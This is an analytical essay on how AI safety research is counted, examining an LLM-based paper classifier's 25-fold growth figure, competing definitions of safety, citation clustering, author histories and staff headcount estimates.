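The Tracker revised its prompt repeatedly until it considered the classification fair under its criteria. Some revision is unavoidable, because nobody writes a good rubric at the first attempt, but a prompt adjusted on a set of papers will look more accurate on those papers than on others. The usual remedy is to stop revising and then test the final prompt on papers that nobody looked at while revising it.

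Revising the prompt could also fit it more closely to recent research. About 91% of the papers in the safety class date from 2024 or later, so anyone checking that class for mistakes will see mostly recent work. The 2019 papers that the model wrongly rejected are scattered among almost 2,700 others, so a casual check is unlikely to find them.

#### Choosing the model

A different model would classify papers slightly differently, and for a rare topic a slight difference can matter a lot. If it classified 1% of all the papers differently, that would be about 558 papers, almost a quarter as many as the whole safety class. For the same reason, two models can agree on most of the corpus and still disagree about many of the safety papers. If a second model also flagged 2,328 papers and agreed with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 97% of the corpus, only about 64% of the papers flagged by each model would also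 be flagged by the other.

The choice of model affects the level of the count, and changing models partway through can also affect the trend. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 because there were so many papers, ending with about 30% Opus and 70% Sonnet. If the models had worked through the papers in order of date, the switch could have produced a jump or a dip in the trend. The Tracker used one model throughout, but adding a new year with a newer model could cause the same problem unless that model also reads the old years.

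### Checks on the labels

The Tracker's post reports no hand-labelled test and no precision or recall for the safety class. Its only error estimate is for a separate search for authors' organisations, which it estimates missed around 10% of affiliations. The post acknowledges that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. Its makers decided against scoring papers for relevance to existential risk because language models judge it poorly.

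*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a fuller set of checks. It uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a close relative of the Tracker's model, to label accepted conference papers from their titles and abstracts. The study then relabelled samples with Gemma 4 26B, a model from a different family, using the same prompts. People reviewed cases where the two models disagreed. They sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases on the initial question of whether a paper was about ethics or safety at all.

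That result supports the choice of DeepSeek's model over Gemma, but it does not measure the error rate, because people reviewed only papers on which the two models disagreed. If both models rejected an old paper because its vocabulary was unfamiliar, nobody would review it. The reviewers also worked from titles and abstracts, so they were no better placed than the models to notice when an abstract exaggerated a paper's relevance to safety. A third check compared the labels with Roytburg and Miller's classification of papers from overlapping venues. The ethics labels agreed closely, but the safety labels differed because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety.

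The Tracker's code, prompts and data are public, along with the model's reasoning, so others can test the classification. The most useful year to test is 2019, which also takes the least time. Only 2,692 papers from that year are outside the safety class, and one person reading an abstract a minute could read them all in about 45 hours.

### How much of the 25-fold rise is secure

The 25-fold figure depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. Although the model read every accepted paper, a count this small depends partly on chance. A few more papers might have been finished by the deadline, or harsher reviewers might have rejected some of the nine. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such variation, a count of nine is compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17 (a 95% interval). With the 2026 share held fixed, the rise could therefore be from about 13-fold to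 55-fold.

Misclassification could matter even more. Suppose the model missed 27 safety papers in 2019, equal to 1% of all papers accepted that year. The true number would be 36 instead of nine, so the model would have found only a quarter of the safety papers. Their share would be 1.3%, and the rise to 2026 would be about sixfold. If instead four of the nine papers didn't belong, the rise would be steeper, at 45-fold.

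Riedel and Deibel's hand-built *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), the source of the RAFT labels, offers a rough check on whether 27 missed papers is realistic. It lists 92 technical safety papers from 2019, including journal articles, preprints and papers from any conference, but only work motivated by the safety of transformative AI. If the true number at the Tracker's three conferences were 36, it would equal nearly 40% of that total. That seems high, though Riedel and Deibel warn that they had no good way to find papers by people outside the main safety organisations.

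The compilers also left out much of the work on robustness and verification. In the comments, a researcher argued that they had included DeepMind papers while omitting almost identical work by others. One compiler, who was not an expert in the field, added some of the missing papers but expected to drop them later because they were too concerned with near-term problems. He said he would drop most of the similar DeepMind papers too. Because the starting count was only nine, a few such decisions could double or halve the measured growth.

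The table repeats the calculations for each possible starting year. The last column shows the result if the model missed safety papers equal to 1% of all papers in the starting year and missed none in 2026.

| Starting year | Rise in share to 2026 | Range allowing for chance | Rise with 1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25-fold | 13 to 55 | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 12-fold | 8 to 18 | 4.9 |
| 2021 | 13-fold | 9 to 19 | 5.0 |
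| 2022 | 8.7-fold | 6.5 to 12 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 5.5-fold | 4.5 to 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 2.0-fold | 1.8 to 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.4-fold | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.2 |

The 1% error cuts the rise since 2019 by three-quarters but the rise since 2024 by only about a fifth. The figures from 2024 onwards are therefore fairly robust to errors of this size, and 2023 can serve as a starting point for a rough estimate. The counts for 2019 to 2022 are good evidence that safety papers were rare at these conferences, but they are too small to support a growth rate or to tell whether the slight fall in share from 2020 to 2021 was real.

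The share nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, and that jump is much harder to explain by missed papers. If the true share was the same in both years, the model must have missed about 174 safety papers in 2023, finding only 37% of the total, and then missed none in 2024. Recall may well have improved somewhat, as more safety research focused on language models and began to resemble the work the rubric describes, but a rise from 37% to 100% in one year would be extraordinary.

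Safety's share of papers would still have risen about 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2026 even if the model had missed safety papers equal to 1% of the 2023 total and wrongly flagged 2% of the non-safety papers in 2026.

The AI Index count suggests that the starting year is the weak point in the Tracker's growth figure. Stanford HAI's keyword search found 162 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2019, 18 times the Tracker's figure for three conferences. By 2025 the totals were much closer, at 641 for the AI Index and 744 for the Tracker. The AI Index includes ordinary computer security and other work that the Tracker leaves out, so the 2019 gap doesn't prove that the Tracker missed anything. But because the 2025 totals are similar, the difference between fourfold growth in the AI Index and 83-fold growth in the Tracker comes mostly from their 2019 counts.

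#### The missing conference in 2026

The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year. The total of 999 safety papers is therefore incomplete, and the 34% increase on 2025 compares two conferences with three. The share of papers about safety is easier to compare, since the Tracker found similar shares at all three conferences.

NeurIPS is unlikely to change the 2026 share much. If it accepted 6,000 papers and 6% were about safety, the share for the whole year would fall from 8.3% to 7.6%. If 10% were about safety, the share would rise to 8.9%. NeurIPS papers are usually the newest of the year, so the partial-year figure may be slightly too low if interest in safety is still growing.

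### Work outside the main conferences

The Tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, so its makers present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole field. Some subjects hardly appear in it. In eight years it found nine papers on AI control, five on model organisms and two on AI welfare. These figures may reflect where people publish more than how much they work on each subject.

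Changes in format can even reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel found that formally published technical safety papers fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but the total rose when they included blog posts. They warned that their data for 2020 were probably incomplete. The Tracker's count of conference papers almost tripled over the same two years, from nine to 26.

The number of accepted safety papers could also grow without researchers writing more of them, if reviewers once thought the subject too speculative and now welcome it. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout the period, but the rate for safety papers may have changed differently. Running the Tracker's prompt on rejected submissions too would show whether this happened, at least for conferences that make them public.

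### A broader collection: S2ORC Safety

*S2ORC Safety* applies a language model to a much wider range of publications. Its publisher, Algorithmic Research Group, selected 16,806 papers from a computer science corpus drawn from S2ORC, a large open collection of scholarly papers. That is about seven times as many papers as in the Tracker's safety class. The selection is deliberately broad and includes research related to safety as well as work on alignment.

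The selection began with a program that converted each paper into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that papers with similar content had similar lists. Another program grouped the papers into clusters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini screened whole clusters and then labelled individual papers. A later pass relabelled papers whose exclusion looked suspicious. Finally, the publisher removed 304 records that had neither a title nor an abstract.

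Screening clusters saves a great deal of reading, but it can let changes in vocabulary distort the count again. An early paper on reward hacking may resemble other early reinforcement-learning papers more than it resembles recent safety papers. If the model rejects a reinforcement-learning cluster that contains it, the model may never judge the paper on its own. Recent papers on reward hacking are more numerous and share more terms, so they are more likely to form a cluster that passes. The method could therefore exaggerate growth even if GPT-5.4 mini correctly labelled every paper it read. The Tracker avoids this risk by classifying each paper individually.

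The extra pass over suspicious exclusions is a sensible response, and the Tracker's post doesn't describe one. How much the pass helps depends on what made an exclusion look suspicious. If papers were flagged for having a modern safety phrase in the abstract, the pass would recover recent papers more readily than old ones. Rechecking only the exclusions also tends to enlarge the dataset, because it can add papers but can't remove any that the model wrongly accepted. A similar pass over doubtful inclusions would offset this.

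The dataset's description gives no error rates or yearly totals, and says that users should not treat the labels as ground truth. It also doesn't identify the source corpus, so the share of papers that passed is uncertain. Algorithmic Research Group also publishes a collection of 1.12 million computer science papers. If that was the source, about 1.5% of the papers passed, compared with 4.2% in the Tracker, although much of computer science has nothing to do with AI. The dataset is more useful for studying what safety papers contain than for counting them. It records each paper's threat model, type of harm and system studied where the model could extract them, so users can select a narrower set without reclassifying all 16,806 papers.

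## How different definitions of AI safety sort the same papers

Published definitions of AI safety disagree about whole subjects, so even a classifier that never misread an abstract would count different papers under different definitions. For example, ETO counts research on reducing bias in AI systems as safety, while the Tracker puts it in a separate class. Such differences change the measured size of the field and can also change how fast it appears to grow.

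### Three working definitions

ETO's definition refers to a system's intended functions and its adverse side effects. Developers often don't state their intentions, so ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. On this assumption, a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates is malfunctioning, and research on preventing the discrimination counts as safety research.

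Under this broad definition, the side effects must come directly from a deployed system, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not count. The definition therefore leaves out some of the large-scale dangers that worry people who prefer a narrow one.

ETO also gives rules of thumb for common subjects. They include work on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human intentions and the monitoring of AI systems. They exclude research agendas, bibliometric studies of the field, theoretical arguments about what fairness means and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Public policy research is less likely to qualify, because it usually aims to change people's incentives rather than AI systems, but governance measures can count if they affect how a deployed system behaves. For example, a paper on a hospital's procedure for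 checking its diagnostic software would presumably count, while a comparison of national AI laws probably would not.

The rule is to leave out any article whose relevance is unclear. This lowers the count and may also exaggerate growth, because abstracts written before the field had settled terms are probably unclear most often.

The Tracker's four classes separate some closely related subjects. Its safety class centres on frontier systems and misalignment (AI that pursues goals people didn't intend), and includes interpretability and adversarial robustness as subdomains. Explainability, reliability and truthfulness belong to another class. A paper on racial bias in a reward model has to go into either safety or ethics, a choice that ETO's yes-or-no label doesn't require.

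*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Its ethics corpus consists of 1,770 papers from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety corpus combines 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as a series of safety workshops at NeurIPS.

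The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about a stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers, and snowball sampling (following citations from papers already known to be relevant) added 117. The review kept about one in seven, excluding papers that weren't mainly about AI, were too specific to one application, or didn't include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation. The 2026 study applied the same criteria to the laboratories' papers. The rule about stated motivation leaves both corpora open to relabelling, because an author can satisfy it by presenting an ordinary method as a contribution to safe AI.

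Even some of the field's best-known papers count as AI safety under one definition but not another. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is one of the 11 influential papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used to start their snowball sampling. ETO's definition would ordinarily exclude it because it is a research agenda.

### Where six kinds of paper go

The table applies the three definitions to six kinds of paper. A fairness audit here tests whether a particular AI system treats groups of people differently. An explanation of an image classifier might be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer.

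| Kind of paper | ETO | The Tracker | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Safety | Unclear: could be safety (adversarial robustness) or the class that includes reliability | Safety or ethics, depending on source |
| Fairness audits | Safety | Ethics and fairness | Ethics if at FAccT or AIES; otherwise usually in neither corpus |
| Explanations of image classifiers | Safety | Probably the class that includes explainability | Safety or ethics, depending on source |
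| Mechanistic interpretability | Safety, as a form of explainability | Safety, but the line with explainability is unclear | Usually safety; ethics if at FAccT or AIES |
| RLHF | Safety if alignment is the main subject; unclear if the aim is a more helpful chatbot | Unclear: could be safety (alignment training) or general capabilities | Usually safety if from a listed laboratory and motivated by safety |
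| Privacy | Mostly outside safety | Unclear: no class name mentions privacy | Safety or ethics, depending on source |

Mechanistic interpretability is the only one of the six that all three definitions would normally count as safety, and even there the boundary is hard to apply. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found that the most cited interpretability paper in their data, from 2014, described a method for seeing what happens deep inside an image classifier. A similar paper today could be classified as either an explanation of an image classifier or interpretability research. ETO would include it either way, but in the Tracker the choice would determine whether it counted as a safety paper.

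Adversarial robustness was the Tracker's largest safety subdomain from 2020 to 2022, yet the whole safety class contains only 105 papers for those years. The AI Index found 668 papers on security and safety in the same period. The Index's scope was wider, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Tracker's model put many papers on adversarially altered images in another class.

The classification of privacy research is the least settled. The 2025 review treats privacy violations as a safety risk and includes methods for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model. Someone adding up results from all three sources could therefore count an unlearning paper as safety research, as ethics research or not at all.

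### Why a broad count tends to grow more slowly

A broad definition usually includes everything in a narrow one, plus some older and larger subjects. The growth factor of the broad count is then a weighted average:

broad growth factor = w × (growth factor of the narrow part) + (1 − w) × (growth factor of the rest),

where w is the narrow part's share of the broad count in the starting year. If that share is small, even explosive growth in the narrow part has little effect on the broad total at first.

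In an invented example, papers on risks from advanced systems start at 10 and double every year, while papers on older safety subjects start at 90 and grow 20% a year.

| Year | Narrow count | Older subjects | Broad count | Broad growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | |
| 1 | 20 | 108 | 128 | 28% |
| 2 | 40 | 130 | 170 | 33% |
| 3 | 80 | 156 | 236 | 39% |
| 4 | 160 | 187 | 347 | 47% |
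| 5 | 320 | 224 | 544 | 57% |

After five years, the narrow count has risen 32-fold and the broad count 5.4-fold, and both counts are accurate. The broad count also seems to accelerate, even though both of its parts grow at constant rates, because the faster-growing part makes up more of the total each year. Someone looking only at the broad count might search for an event in year 4 or 5 that caused sudden growth.

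Toner and Acharya grouped the research literature by citations and found five clusters with a lot of work on robustness or interpretability. By mid-2021, these clusters held 11,158 papers. After reading samples, they estimated that between 79% and 96% of the papers in each cluster were relevant, or nearly 10,000 in total. A count that includes these papers starts from a much higher base than the Tracker's, which begins with nine papers in 2019.

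A broad count grows more slowly than a narrow one only if the older subjects it includes are no longer growing quickly, so the effect of the definition depends on the starting year as well as on the subjects. In Toner and Acharya's data, the robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017, after two papers had introduced adversarial examples. A broad count that began in 2014 would have risen steeply during those years, perhaps faster than a narrow one.

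Since the Tracker classifies every accepted paper, its public data can show the effect of broadening the definition of safety. Adding the truthfulness and explainability class to the safety class for every year would give a broader trend from the same conferences and model. Papers that move between the two classes would not affect the combined count. If the combined count grew much more slowly than safety alone, the boundary between the classes would explain some of the Tracker's 25-fold rise in share.

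### The case for a broad definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that recent debate ties AI safety too closely to existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They think this framing may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of catastrophe.

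Some researchers prefer to place AI safety within a longer history of engineering, alongside the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. Engineers in those fields test systems under unusual conditions and try to prevent failures, and much AI research has the same aims. Many technical problems also can't be classed as only near-term or only long-term. For example, resistance to adversarial attacks matters for a road-sign detector now and would matter for a much more capable system later.

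A broad count is less likely to include one paper and exclude another with the same content just because their authors belong to different communities. If a university group and an AI safety organisation both develop a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, it would be strange to count only the organisation's paper.

The review's evidence is weaker than these arguments. The largest group among the 383 papers deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, including the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think this breadth challenges the narrow view of the field. But they searched for words beginning with "robust", so they were bound to find a lot of research on robustness. They also searched databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, while much of the research on advanced systems appears as preprints or forum posts. They acknowledge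 this gap and say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

### The case for a narrow definition and the charge of safetywashing

People often count safety papers to find out whether research on the dangers of advanced AI is keeping up with the technology. A broad total is a poor measure of this. In the invented example, older subjects make up 90% of the papers in the starting year, so a 10% rise in those subjects would add nearly as many papers as a doubling of research on the dangers of advanced AI. The total could keep rising for years even if that research did not grow.

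A narrow definition is also hard to apply, because somebody must decide which dangers are serious and which research might help with them, and reasonable people disagree about both.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a boundary based on measurement in *Safetywashing*. They were concerned that AI developers could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. For a paper count, safetywashing is a form of relabelling.

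To see how easily it could happen, they collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general capabilities, such as mathematics and reasoning. They gave each model a single capabilities score using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test scores that varies most between models. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' capabilities ranking matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

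Two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capabilities. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment tests looked much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that AI safety should mean research goals that can be separated empirically from general improvements in capability. Under that definition, an RLHF paper whose main result is a higher score on MT-Bench would have a weak claim to be safety research.

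One reply, which Ren and colleagues raise themselves, is that a system could keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, so alignment needs its own research even if it usually improves with capability. They call such arguments dubious because equally convincing ones exist on the other side. If the failures persist in more capable models, they say, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but research on those failures could still be safety research.

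The correlations also compare different models, so they don't show what a particular technique does. A new training method might halve a model's harmful answers without making it more capable. The benchmark that measured those answers could still correlate strongly with capability, because larger models tend to do better on it. And a property can matter for safety even if it improves as models become more capable. A correlation might mean that the problem needs less dedicated research, but that is a judgement about priorities, and papers can be counted without making it.

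The proposal would be hard to use as a rule for sorting papers. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks were separate from capability, so a reader couldn't identify them from an abstract. Much research on governance or theory has no benchmark. The correlations could also change with each generation of models, which could move a paper in or out of the field even though its text stayed the same. The models in the study, which included Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now old. Under ETO's cruder rule, which works on text, an article is less likely to count if it relies on benchmark gains as critical evidence of its value.

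### How much safety and ethics overlap

The 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gives the best evidence on what separates safety papers from ethics papers. They listed the risks and remedies studied in each field. One of them then read the title and abstract of all 3,550 papers, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories. The annotator did this once using only the lists for the paper's own field and once using both fields' lists, which showed where papers from one corpus fitted the other field's categories.

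The study found seven areas of risk common to AI safety and AI ethics, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data and malicious use. Researchers in both fields also use saliency maps, elicit human preferences and study machine unlearning. Jailbreaks, a typical safety subject, now appear in the ethics corpus.

Ethics and safety papers can study the same subject with different aims. Ethics papers tend to treat explanations as a way to hold somebody accountable after a system fails, while safety papers use them to prevent the failure. Other subjects appear almost entirely in one corpus. The safety corpus has almost no research that involves affected people in a system's design, and the ethics corpus has no work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

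The two corpora have become more similar over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each title and abstract into an embedding and found that safety papers were moving closer to the average ethics paper, with no matching movement from ethics towards safety. They suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. If the tools are responsible, the two fields could become harder to separate with a classifier even though their research hasn't changed.

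The makeup of the safety corpus could also have contributed to the apparent convergence. The 383 papers from the review date from 2023 or earlier and come largely from databases of peer-reviewed work, with an emphasis on robustness. The later papers all come from laboratories and individual researchers, and some of those laboratories, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, specialise in policy. Policy papers probably resemble ethics papers more than papers on noisy data do. Comparing only papers from the same laboratories in every year would help separate this effect from real convergence.

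### Sorting by venue or employer

Sorting papers by source requires much less reading and avoids some of the problems with keywords. A FAccT paper stays in the ethics corpus whatever words its authors choose. But a FAccT paper about jailbreaks also goes into the ethics corpus, while the same paper could have gone into the safety corpus if it had come from a listed laboratory's website. An increase in safety papers at FAccT would therefore be counted as growth in ethics.

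A list of employers misses people who do the same work elsewhere. The Tracker checked the full text of its safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found one in only about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link, compared with 150 of the 954 it could retrieve for 2026. A count limited to linked papers would have risen 30-fold, while the count of all retrieved safety papers rose 106-fold. The narrower count grew more slowly here because most of the new papers came from researchers outside the established organisations.

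A list of organisations also reflects when it was written. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list includes the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, whose papers can add to the count only from that year onwards. If some of its researchers had previously published similar work at universities that aren't on the list, their move would look like new safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge a risk of selection bias and use the corpus to compare subjects, which it suits much better than measuring growth.

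## Checks that do not depend on wording: citations, authors and headcounts

Researchers who rename a topic usually keep citing the papers that founded it, and most keep the same employer. Citations, authors' publication records and staff numbers are therefore useful for checking a trend found in keywords or abstracts. None of these checks is completely independent of wording, because someone still has to decide which citations, authors or employers are relevant to AI safety.

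### Grouping papers by citation links

Toner and Acharya worked with CSET's Map of Science, which sorts research papers into clusters according to their citation links. The sorting ignores vocabulary, so two papers on the same problem can land in the same cluster even if they have no technical terms in common. But the map doesn't identify the clusters that concern safety. Toner and Acharya found those in four steps:

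1. They divided safety into robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn its goal from people instead of specifying it directly), and chose 25 search terms.
2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI. This left 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster and dropped those about other subjects, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. This left 13.
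4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

One of the documents they drew their terms from lists distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration as topics in robustness research. They made search terms from the last two but left out "distributional shift" because people use it in many areas of machine learning. Leaving out a term matters less here than in an ordinary keyword query, because a paper that mentions only distributional shift still counts if it belongs to one of the eight clusters.

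The 5% threshold lets the method follow work whose name has changed. Suppose a cluster contains 100 early papers and 500 later ones on the same problem, and only 60 papers, all of them later ones, use a search term. A keyword query would show growth from 0 to 60. Because 10% of the cluster matches, it passes the threshold, so all 600 papers count and the measured growth is fivefold. The result still depends on keywords, because with 25 matching papers instead of 60, the cluster would fall below the threshold and none of its 600 papers would count.

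Here is what Toner and Acharya found in the years up to about 2020:

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share judged relevant, by cluster | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% | Almost no papers before 2014, very fast growth from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% | Fast growth in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% | More early papers, slower growth |

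The relevance figures for reward learning are unreliable. Toner and Acharya give 81% for one cluster in their main text and 56% for the same cluster in their appendix. They also had trouble deciding whether to include research on robots that learn by imitating people, and concluded that reward learning fits awkwardly into AI safety.

The eight clusters held about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters, so Toner and Acharya suggested that safety might be less than 1% of AI research. They noted that relevant papers are probably scattered through other clusters too.

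Two features of their method could have distorted the growth they measured. They estimated relevance for each cluster as a whole, not for each year. If a cluster began as ordinary robotics and later turned to human feedback, its safety research grew faster than the cluster did. Also, in the third step, they read only titles from the previous five years. A cluster whose safety work had dwindled by then could easily have failed that step, which would make the field's growth look more uniform than it was.

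### Where citation links stop helping

Citations reflect communities of researchers, which may not match the topic being counted. One of the discarded clusters consisted mainly of work on language processing, including studies of how neural networks represent language. Toner and Acharya judged about 16% of its papers relevant but found it very hard to decide which ones qualified. Much of the early research on probing was probably in this cluster, so the method left out the work that researchers later started calling mechanistic interpretability.

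*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned general worries about AI into technical problems, was also outside the eight clusters. Its citation links put it in a cluster with books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Fewer than half of the papers in that cluster were about AI, so it didn't qualify, but Toner and Acharya described it separately.

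Citations also don't distinguish safety research from routine use of a method that safety researchers invented. A paper on making RLHF more efficient will cite much the same founding papers as one on how RLHF can go wrong. Following citations finds more of the relevant papers, but someone still has to read them to decide which are about safety.

To extend the series to later years and get a usable trend, one would have to cluster the whole literature again and apply the four steps to all years at once. An update to the map in August 2021 redrew the clusters, so the eight from the study no longer exist in their original form, and Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new ones. A count that switched from the old clusters to their nearest matches after the update could rise or fall just because the clusters changed.

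### Who writes the additional papers

The Tracker's search for known safety organisations and funders behind its papers splits the growth into two parts:

| | 2019 | 2026 (without NeurIPS) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30 |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 | 201 |
| All safety papers with available text | 9 | 954 | 106 |

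The factor of 201 means little by itself because it starts from only four papers. The fall in the linked share, from 56% to 16%, is more informative, but the 56% is just five papers out of nine, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 21% to 86% (95% interval). Missed affiliations can't explain the fall, since correcting for the estimated 10% would move only about 17 papers from 2026 into the linked group.

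The linked papers come from many organisations. MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 of them over the whole period, and Google DeepMind led 42. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is acknowledged in 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder is acknowledged in more than ten.

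The 804 unlinked papers could come from mainstream researchers taking up AI safety or from relabelling, since both would produce the same numbers. A university researcher who has worked on robust classifiers for ten years and now writes "safety" in the abstract would appear as a new author with no link to a safety organisation. Low recall in the early years would have a similar effect. In 2019, people outside the safety organisations were less likely to use those organisations' vocabulary, so the Tracker's model may have missed a larger share of their papers than of insiders' papers.

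### Checking what the new authors published before

One can separate these explanations by looking at the same people's earlier work. The Tracker publishes its list of safety papers, so one could easily draw a random sample of the unlinked ones from 2026. For each paper, a researcher would collect what one of its authors published from, say, 2019 to 2022. Readers would then judge the old and new papers under the same written definition without seeing the dates, although a mention of ChatGPT will often reveal the period.

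| Author's earlier papers | Paper from 2026 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About safety | About safety | The author was already doing such work. If the original count missed it, part of the measured growth comes from better recall. |
| Not about safety | About safety | The author changed subject, which is real growth. |
| None | About safety | The author is new to research, which is also real growth. |
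| Not about safety | Not about safety | The wording may have changed, but the paper is a false positive. |

Relabelling can appear in either the top or the bottom row. If the definition covers the relabelled work, the count should include papers from both before and after the change in terminology, and otherwise it should exclude them all.

It would be best to run the test on both the first and last authors. The first author is often a student with no earlier papers, who would look like a new arrival even if their supervisor's group had studied the same problem for a decade. In machine learning, the last author is usually the supervisor. A sample of 200 papers would be enough to estimate a share of 25% to within about 6 percentage points.

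This test finds people who came into the field but not those who left. Measuring net movement would also require taking people who published safety papers from 2019 to 2022 and checking what they publish now.

### Counting people instead of papers

If the number of safety researchers has grown as fast as the number of papers, relabelling is a less likely explanation for the growth in papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post without peer review, has the most detailed estimate of staff. It lists organisations that do technical safety research, with each one's founding date and estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs, in which two half-time employees count as one). The estimates came from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and the last step was "an intuitive guess".

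The list contains 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs. From 2010 to 2025, the number of organisations grew 24% a year and the number of FTEs grew 21% a year. A separate list for policy, advocacy and other non-technical work contains 49 organisations with 500 FTEs.

The 21% reflects organisations opening and closing, not hiring, because the author had no staff numbers for past years and assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now. DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, although it was a small start-up then. Those 30 make up more than half of the roughly 50 FTEs that the model gives for 2015. One reader who had been around at the time remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

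Overstating early headcounts makes growth look slower. If DeepMind's safety staff had instead grown evenly from one person in 2010 to 30 in 2025, there would have been about 11 in 2015. The author's earlier estimate, from 2022, assumed even growth, so the two historical series aren't comparable.

Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals avoids having to reconstruct past headcounts. The estimate doubled in three years from about 300 technical FTEs, which is growth of 26% a year. But *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also added organisations to the list, some of which already existed in 2022. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low.

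Papers grew much faster than staff over the same three years:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff (FTEs) | about 300 | about 600 | 2 |
| Combined arXiv search | 427 | 3,813 | 8.9 |
| Safety papers in the Tracker | 48 | 744 | 15.5 |

If the listed staff had written all the papers in the arXiv search, their output would have risen from 1.4 papers per FTE to 6.4. This is hard to believe, even if language models helped with the writing. Most of the additional papers must be work by people who are not on the list, papers that the search should not have counted, or a mix of both.

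One ordinary reason for the gap is that the list covers organisations that specialise in safety or have a safety team, so it leaves out a professor who spends a third of her time on the subject and the students who work with her. Commenters pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley estimated its technical staff at 18, while an early version of the list had 10. The list also has errors that inflate the count. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25 non-technical FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

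Staff can also change what they produce. Linked papers in the Tracker rose 30-fold in seven years, or about 63% a year, far faster than any estimate of staff growth. Some of this increase is probably due to a move from forum posts to conferences. Some of it comes from programmes such as MATS, whose participants write papers but are not permanent staff anywhere. Conversely, people who test models before release or advise governments may do safety work full time and never publish a paper.

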